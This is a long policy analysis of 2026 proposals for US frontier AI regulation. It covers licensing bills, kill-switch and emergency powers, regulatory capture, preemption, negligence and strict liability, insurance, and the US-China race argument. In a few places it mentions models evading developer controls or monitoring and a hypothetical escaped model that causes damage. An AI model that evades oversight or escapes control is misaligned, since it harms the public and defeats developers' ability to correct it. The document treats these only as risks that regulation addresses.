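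SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. A developer that replaces its best model every six months would release three generations before the evaluators started work. Some delay is unavoidable because the government has to hire people and write standards, but Congress could introduce simpler duties earlier, such as incident reporting, which doesn't require new evaluators.

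None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but Trump could veto a licensing bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many more Republicans than the one who is now a sponsor.

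### The Senate draft and the companies' proposals

Senators from both parties had seemed ready to act earlier. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By 9 October, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were reportedly working on a bill, but a deal still looked a long way off.

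The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would set a high bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government would need to identify a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government would also have to make its case to a court. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

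Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This is possible because a statute that lists the only grounds for blocking a release could rule out other powers officials now rely on. The draft's high bar does help protect a company from an administration that wants to punish it, which Anthropic has particular reason to fear. But officials can rarely see that a harm is imminent before someone tries to cause it. A model that could guide a terrorist through making a pathogen is dangerous on the day of its release, even if nobody yet knows of a terrorist who plans to use it.

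OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would make testing by CAISI compulsory but would give CAISI no power to block a model. If the tests weren't finished by a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that such a requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A company might have a legitimate reason to prefer a deadline, since without one an agency could delay a product indefinitely by doing nothing. But a company can also benefit from a deadline if the agency lacks the money to finish testing on time.

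Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The bill would complement any of the others, because a developer can't obey an order to stop a model without the technical means to do so. It has a better chance of passing than most, since Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

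### One model, three weeks before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 21 days. The model can break into the networks of most mid-sized companies. Filters stop ordinary users from using it this way, and the developer thinks the filters are good enough, but an outside tester has gotten past them twice.

Under the June order, the developer could ask the NSA whether the model is covered and offer the government some time with it. Giving officials the full 30 days would require postponing the launch, and the developer could lawfully give them no time at all. But the White House would probably ask for a limited preview, as it did with GPT-5.6, and the developer would probably agree.

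If OpenAI's blueprint were law, CAISI would have to test the model. If the deadline fell on day 20 and CAISI needed six weeks, the release would go ahead without a result. Even if CAISI finished early and confirmed that the filters were weak, the developer could release the model, though it would find that decision hard to defend after an attack.

Under Anthropic's bill, an evaluator would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. An evaluator who finished on day 20 could report on day 23, two days after the launch. Even with an earlier report, the government would have to persuade a judge. It could show that the possible damage was large enough, because the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide, but it might have no answer when the developer's lawyers asked who was about to attack.

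Officials using the July FRONTIER Act would face the same question about imminence, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend the release first. A provisional order on day 20 would hold the model back for about 45 days, long enough for the developer to repair the filters or for officials to assemble evidence for a final order. If the secretary did nothing and no attorney general went to court, the developer would release the model on schedule.

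Under MONITOR, the developer couldn't launch the model until it obtained approval. If it applied three weeks before the planned launch and the review took six weeks, the launch would slip by three weeks. Officials could turn the developer down because it hadn't shown that its filters worked, without finding that an attack was imminent.

If the SAFE AI Act were fully working, this last-minute rush should not happen, because government evaluators would have tested the model months earlier, before staff began using it, and could have required better filters then. But those evaluators might not exist in the first 18 months after the law passed. The secretary would then have only the emergency power, and would have three weeks to find a serious and immediate danger with little independent evidence.

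### Does the government know enough?

A regulator can misuse even a well-designed power if it doesn't understand the technology. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too little to assess models systematically. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends roughly $1 billion a year overseeing fewer than 100 power reactors, along with other nuclear sites. An agency that can't afford enough experts will tend to either approve or delay whatever it doesn't understand.

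The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues for licensing private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet. If so, private firms lack them too, and the argument depends on who could recruit people to invent them. Private firms can pay more. The Institute for Security and Technology argues instead that, with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors, which would have to be built first. That seems right for so few companies, provided Congress lets the agency pay competitive salaries. Congress could cover the cost by charging developers a fee, as it does with nuclear operators.

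The government also has more expertise than its critics suggest. The NSA probably knows more about sophisticated cyberattacks than any AI company does, and the Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons. The government knows least about alignment, where even the companies don't know how to prove that a model is safe. Officials can know less than the developer there, as long as they know enough to recognise that it hasn't proved its claim, which METR's small team managed to do with Anthropic's Risk Report.

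### Would the industry capture its regulator?

A regulator with enough expertise can still end up serving the companies it regulates, which economists call capture. The Federal Aviation Administration has set safety limits that have served the public well for decades, but it let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. This seemed reasonable because Boeing knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

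AI regulators would be unusually easy for the industry to capture. A few companies employ most of the experts, so officials might well go on to work for a company they oversee. Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices for years, as they would under SAFE, could come to share its assumptions. Congress could reduce the danger by rotating evaluators between companies, publishing their findings, and requiring them to wait before joining the industry.

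Large companies might also welcome regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% from one with $100 million. Third Way therefore wants any vetting system to protect competition. The July FRONTIER Act dealt with the problem by putting heavier duties on the biggest spenders, and few small companies can afford a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations anyway.

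A captured regulator could be worse than the present arrangement, in which developers judge their own safety. People may be less careful if they believe a model has been independently checked, and a federal law that overrides state rules would remove other officials who might have noticed the regulator's failures. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to let several authorities enforce the law. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could have gone to court over a dangerous model even if federal officials chose not to act.

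### Could a president misuse the power?

Someone who trusts the technical staff may still worry about the politicians above them. A president could hold up a critic's model for months while approving a friend's in a week. CAISSI's staff reportedly answer to the White House, which adds to the concern. If so, a president's aides could see an unwelcome test result before anyone outside government does, and decide what to do with it.

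The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a warning about how an administration may treat a company that resists it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut it out of defence work. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*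 (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The Pentagon reasonably doesn't want a supplier deciding in wartime which orders its software will follow, but it could have addressed this by buying from someone else. The dispute was about what the military buys, not which models the public may use, so it doesn't prove that officials would abuse a licensing law. It does show that a developer can face severe consequences for refusing the government, which makes a "voluntary" request to delay a release harder to turn down.

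Opponents of licensing can reasonably object to giving any administration an open-ended veto. But the current administration already influences releases with hardly any legal limits, so rejecting every bill would not reduce the danger of political misuse. A statute could reduce it by requiring officials to apply a published standard, give written reasons and meet a deadline, and by letting developers appeal. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office says the SAFE AI Act would provide due process.

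Emergency powers need the most careful drafting, because officials will use them before a judge has heard the evidence. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one and whether anyone has rehearsed it. The expiry dates in the July FRONTIER Act are a good protection against a secretary who halts a model out of spite, because the secretary would have to defend the decision within weeks. A secretary with a good reason could still act without waiting for a trial. Anthropic's draft requires a court's permission first, which protects the developer better but could leave a dangerous model in use while the court decides.

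Congress might also move the regulator out of the president's direct control. All three bills put it in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. This structure protects the commission better but not completely, since Trump dismissed one member, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

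### Should federal law override state law?

A federal law can allow states to add stricter rules (a floor) or bar them from doing so (a ceiling). Congress has argued more about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, than about any question of testing.

Obernolte and Trahan argued in June that the country needs one clear national framework that protects Americans and supports innovation. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest state can end up making the rules for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. States also lack the intelligence agencies that know most about foreign hackers and weapons. Two states' laws could also be impossible to follow together, for instance if one required developers to publish test results that the other required them to keep secret.

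Most differences between state laws are much easier to handle than that. For example, a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will also meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline. Fifty sets of forms would be a nuisance and an expense, but frontier developers can afford the lawyers to handle them.

The main objection to preemption is that states have passed AI safety laws and Congress hasn't. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, replied in a report reposted by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it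 overrode so many state laws. Conservatives object too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The sponsors narrowed their limits on state law in stages. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from creating new duties for developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still have regulated how people use AI and kept their laws on consumer protection, privacy and children. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends this narrower version as an answer to critics of the June draft. But Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, because those three areas are central to what California and New York require. Trahan's November revision, MONITOR and SAFE all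 set federal minimums that states can exceed, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable.

Preemption is still disputed, because the Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic has since admitted its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Preemption is also the main thing Congress can offer companies for accepting stricter federal rules. A federal floor would give companies a new regulator while leaving them subject to state regulators, so its supporters may find it harder to win the votes they need.

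Steinhauser's test suggests a fair bargain in which Congress could override a state rule only when a federal rule on the same subject is at least as strict and already in force. If a law like SAFE cancelled state rules on the day it passed and imposed most of its own 18 months later, developers would have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now. California may also act sooner than Congress. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended letting the state order emergency shutdowns to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January. A federal limit on state rules could stop California from adopting the shutdown power before any federal regulator was ready to use its own.

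## Liability: the duty of care and who pays for harm

Until Congress lets officials block a model, the law restrains most developers mainly through the threat of lawsuits. Ramakrishnan (2026), a law professor at Yale, notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, covers new technologies without new legislation. Courts usually step in only after an injury, but a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

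### How much care a developer owes

Negligence is the claim that most clearly applies to AI developers. An injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

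Suppose delaying a release to finish safety work would cost a developer $5 billion, and releasing without the delay carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people. The Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.7 million in 2024 when weighing safety rules. Rounding that down to $13 million, a million deaths are a loss of $13 trillion, so the expected loss is $13 billion. If the delay would remove the whole risk, the duty of care requires it. If it would remove only a fifth of the risk, it would prevent $2.6 billion of expected harm, and the developer may release without it. The delay's cost equals the harm it prevents when it removes about 38% of the risk.

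The formula applies to each precaution separately, so a developer that is allowed to skip the delay must still take cheaper ones. If a $500 million monitoring system would remove the same fifth of the risk, leaving it out is negligent.

The burden of a precaution also includes what other people lose because of it, such as patients who wait longer for a drug that the model would have helped to find. Ramakrishnan considers this an advantage of negligence over stricter rules. The formula's weak point is that it depends on the probability of the accident. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only $1.3 billion, and the developer has no duty to delay, even if delaying would remove all the danger. The two sides' experts would argue over the probability in front of jurors who already know that the accident happened. Judges seldom give juries the formula, though. They usually ask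 what a reasonably careful person would have done.

### Why industry custom is no defence

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand had rejected the kind of defence a developer might offer, that none of its competitors would have delayed either. Two tugs were towing coal barges in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Other captains heard the storm forecast by radio and took shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still held the owners of these tugs responsible, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

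The parallel in AI is monitoring. A court could decide that a developer without a system like OpenAI's should have had one, even if few companies did. The comparison is imperfect because a radio was cheap and plainly worked, while monitoring is expensive and models can sometimes evade it.

Industry custom counts for more in court when a developer falls below it than when a developer meets it. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Breaking a statute meant to prevent the same kind of harm can be conclusive evidence. A voluntary safety framework could therefore matter in court even if no regulator enforces it. A developer that skipped a test it had promised in its framework would struggle to persuade a jury that the test was unnecessary.

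### Harms that negligence law misses

Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. The customer may have no claim against the developer, because negligence law rarely imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

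He also thinks courts ask too much of some victims. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the family should be able to reach a jury by proving what the chatbot wrote, without paying experts to find the mistake in the company's training. A 2025 California law already bars defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

Product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, would help some of these victims. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act to classify AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) quotes Hawley's comparison with a defective toy car that injures a child.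 The comparison fits a chatbot that a family has paid for much better than it fits a model that does damage before anyone sells it, as in the Hugging Face break-in, or a stolen one. Negligence law can apply in those last two cases.

### The argument for strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, even if they took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, another law professor, gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. Such activities are uncommon and create large risks for other people even when done carefully. Weil argues that developing frontier AI is similar.

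Negligence law gives a developer no reason to worry about danger that remains after it has taken reasonable care. Suppose the developer in the earlier example takes every precaution that Hand's formula requires, and a 1-in-5,000 chance of the accident remains. The expected loss is $2.6 billion, but the developer would owe the victims nothing if the accident happened. Under strict liability, it would have to consider whether the release was worth that expected loss. It would also have a reason to look for safeguards that a court would not know to require.

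The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would classify developing, training and releasing frontier models as abnormally dangerous. It would apply only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could collect full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would exempt businesses that merely use a model and void contracts that make them cover the developer's liability.

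Courts might hesitate to reach the same result without a statute, because the rule doesn't cover activities in common use. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI. The Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, treats power lines as in common use even though few companies run them, and a developer's lawyers would surely cite that example.

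The economic objection is more serious. Suppose a model would earn its developer $2 billion and bring the public another $10 billion in benefits, with the same $2.6 billion of expected harm. Releasing it would be good for society, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose money and might hold it back. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is incomplete because developers don't collect the full value of the good they do.

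Ramakrishnan shows how far a general liability rule could reach with the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Almost nobody would make the developer pay for the theft just because the lessons were good. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this result by covering only catastrophes, but it could still punish a careful developer for a rare misuse of a very useful model.

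Some critics distrust any expansion of liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes how judges and scholars built the world's most expansive liability system, mostly without a legislative vote and with consequences they didn't intend. A reader's response on Hyperdimensional points out that someone has to bear the loss, and if a careless developer doesn't, an injured bystander who never agreed to the risk will. This is a convincing defence of negligence law, but it is less useful for defending strict liability, because a careful developer and an innocent bystander are both blameless. Supporters of strict liability have to argue from incentives, or from the fairness of charging whoever profits from the risk.

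### When a lawsuit comes too late

Neither rule works well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the first example is worth $1 trillion. An accident that kills a million people would do $13 trillion in harm and bankrupt the company, but its shareholders would lose only $1 trillion. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, their expected loss is only $1 billion, so they would save money on average by refusing the $5 billion delay, even though Hand's formula requires it. The company would have to be worth at least $5 trillion for the threat of lawsuits alone to make the delay worthwhile.

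Bankruptcy also weakens the economic objection to strict liability. With a 1-in-5,000 risk, the same company would expect to pay $200 million rather than $2.6 billion, so strict liability is much less likely to make it withhold a useful model.

Causation can also be hard to prove. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a successful terrorist attack from 6% to 10%, and an attack takes place. If no chat records or other evidence show how the attackers prepared, the chance that the attack would not have happened without the model is 40%. A civil court normally requires proof that the model more likely than not caused the attack, so the victims would lose. The victims of every similar attack would lose too, although two in five of those attacks would not have happened without the model.

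No one could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Even after a smaller one, a court case can take years, while the developer may replace its best model every few months.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make developers less open. An engineer's memo about a dangerous flaw may become the best evidence against the company, so managers may conclude that it's safer not to look for flaws. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society depends on these companies to discover the risks. He defends negligence law but concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and that the country urgently needs regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand.

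### Insurance and the nuclear model

One remedy is to make developers pay heavily for near misses. The Institute for Law & AI wants them to face consequences when a limited harm suggests that a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Weil has proposed using punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. If an escaped model did $10 million of damage and had a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected harm from the possible deaths would be $1.3 billion. A court could add that sum to the award while the company was still able to pay. But the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution permits few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation, or about $90 million in this example.

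Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims of a medium-sized disaster got paid. If every frontier developer had to carry $50 billion of coverage, the victims of a $10 billion cyberattack would be paid even if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers could also charge careful developers less, or refuse to cover a model until its developer fixed the safeguards. But they would first have to estimate the risk, which they normally do from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Some American insurers have begun excluding AI from ordinary business policies.

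Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each plant's operator buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they run, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In exchange, the law caps what operators owe, and Congress decides how to handle losses above the cap.

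The shared fund gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings affect what operators pay for insurance. A similar fund might make OpenAI, Google and Anthropic much more interested in one another's monitoring. But $16 billion would cover only about 1,200 deaths at $13 million each. A cap on liability leaves the public to pay for the worst accidents, so it makes sense only if a regulator already limits their probability, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to do.

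### From SB 1047 to the SAFE AI Act

California nearly adopted a duty of care for frontier developers in 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and allowed the attorney general to sue them. An earlier draft required safety plans that gave "reasonable assurance" against such harm. The Institute for Law & AI objected that developers should pay for a catastrophe whether or not the state could prove that their plans fell short. Otherwise, it argued, they might focus on satisfying the attorney general and neglect the danger.

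Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them, and so could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't make developers liable for a catastrophe.

The duty of care came back in the Senate negotiations of September 2026. According to Stan, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That is vaguer than Hand's test, because a company can aim to prevent a disaster and still skip a precaution that was worth its cost. It was also unclear whether victims could sue, because the negotiators had not published a text.

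The December draft of the SAFE AI Act goes further and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, Hashim and colleagues report. If this means liability without proof of fault, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses from OpenAI without showing that anyone had been careless. The clause fits an escaped model well but seems to fit misuse badly, since a model that follows a criminal's instructions isn't acting on its own. Victims of misuse would probably have to sue for negligence instead. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, published in October, would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

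Other proposals would reduce liability to reward good behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a bargain in which a company gets immunity for accepting outside audits and disclosing what it does. Illinois SB 3444 would require less. According to *AI liability Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*, which cites WIRED, the bill would protect a developer from liability for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or for $1 billion in damage. The developer would only need to have published its safety reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a company that carelessly skipped the $5 billion delay could owe nothing for a million deaths.

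OpenAI reportedly backed the Illinois bill. In its blueprint for federal law, however, the company accepts liability for severe harms with no blanket exemption. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are already suing OpenAI under existing law. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Of the eight, all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while it reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people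 toward suicide and helped some plan violent attacks. The complaints also cover hacking, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Industry-wide rules are reasonable policy, but supporting them doesn't answer an accusation about what OpenAI told its own customers. As the tug case shows, being safer than competitors wouldn't be a complete defence to negligence either.

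The states are relying on consumer protection law, which they have also used against social media companies. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, discusses the suits alongside Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion over children's safety. A state that sues for deception can focus on what the company claimed about its product, and may not have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death. But this approach would do little against a developer that openly warned of a catastrophe and released its model anyway.

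## Speed against caution: the argument from the race

A developer that warned of a catastrophe and released its model anyway would probably defend itself by pointing to its rivals. If it had held back, someone less careful would have got there first. On this view speed is a duty, and a company that slows down to be safe is letting everyone else down. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

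1. Someone will build AGI soon, whatever any one developer decides.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage.
3. A careful American developer, or the American government, would use that advantage better than its rivals would.
4. Caution costs the lead.
5. Moving fast is therefore the responsible course.

### Who makes the argument

President Trump argued for speed on 13 September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A day earlier, Dario Amodei had urged the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had agreed with him. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security. Two weeks later, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country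 in the lead should not open its technology to the one behind (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). The White House had nevertheless just agreed to hold talks with China about AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", has been the most specific about what the United States risks by being cautious. In June he warned that "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could lose the country its race with China. The United States was only six to nine months ahead, he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, so "every month counts". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worries as much about money. Its *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington,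 D.C. at Our AI Moment* warns that a bureaucratic "safety" mindset could endanger trillions of dollars in investment and tens of trillions in later gains.

The investor Marc Andreessen has said "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China "wins global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which quotes him, traces how technology companies have used the race with China to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation. Their interest in the argument is a reason to check their facts, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The blog post *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* criticized Amodei for also stressing the need to beat China, but he has since called for the whole industry to slow down.

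Marsh makes a more careful version of the argument in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the research group AI Futures. He sees a strong case that the United States would use the power of advanced AI more wisely than China, and that a bigger lead would let it spend more on safety without falling behind.

### How far ahead are American companies?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between three and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese company's model, released in June, was about as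 capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December, a gap of six months. At cyber operations the gap was only about four months.

The gap varies widely between tests. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at designing the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models got through 28.5. In another test, it never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts, while the best models did so in about 20 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

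China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put the difference in performance at about 3% in October. A percentage like that is a poor measure of how many months apart the models are, because good models all score near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

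All these comparisons use released models. Anthropic kept its most capable model for internal use in July, so the true gap may be larger, unless Chinese companies are holding back strong models as well.

The gap also depends heavily on access to American chips and on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Neither has anything to do with American safety rules. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have worked much harder to prevent distillation, and on 19 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai has missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, and that Moonshot expects the time between its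 major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad. According to Parekh (2026), researchers at DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in October and thought it could widen to nine if distillation became impossible. Parekh's account, in the newsletter *AI*, draws on The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

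### Will someone build it anyway, and would being first last?

The claim that someone will build AGI soon is partly a forecast about other people's choices. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have weaker models to copy. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. A developer seven months behind a leader it copies might need much more than seven months to reach the same level alone. Nobody knows how much more, since Chinese companies also do original research and increasingly use Huawei's chips. American companies can hardly treat AGI's early arrival as inevitable when they are spending enormous sums to bring it about. A single company has a better excuse, because its American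 competitors would continue if it slowed down.

The idea that being first brings a lasting advantage depends mainly on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its models double the pace of its work. In the six months the follower takes to reach the leader's present level, the leader makes a year's normal progress, so its lead in capability doubles.

So far, though, leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI found in May that the best models with published weights had trailed the best private ones by only four months on average since January. A thief who stole a model's weights could close the gap at once. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

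The leader in the race could make a temporary advantage permanent by using it against its rivals, but that plan is alarming. Marsh describes four ways a race with China might end. The United States could use controlled AI to impose its will on the rest of the world. It could hand power early to AI systems that might be misaligned. China could see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal later, when each would find it harder to verify what the other was doing.

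### Would the American winner be careful?

There is evidence that American models are safer in some respects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the government tests. The developers of both models publish the weights, so users can remove any safeguards. An American government that misused AGI would also still face elections, courts and a free press, which the Chinese government would not.

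These are good reasons to prefer a careful American winner to a Chinese one, but much weaker reasons to prefer a hurried American winner. The point of racing was for a careful developer to win, and a developer that drops its safety work to get ahead is no longer careful. If nobody can control the system, its builder gains no advantage from it, and the rest of the world is no safer for the builder being American. Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and winning the race would not solve that problem.

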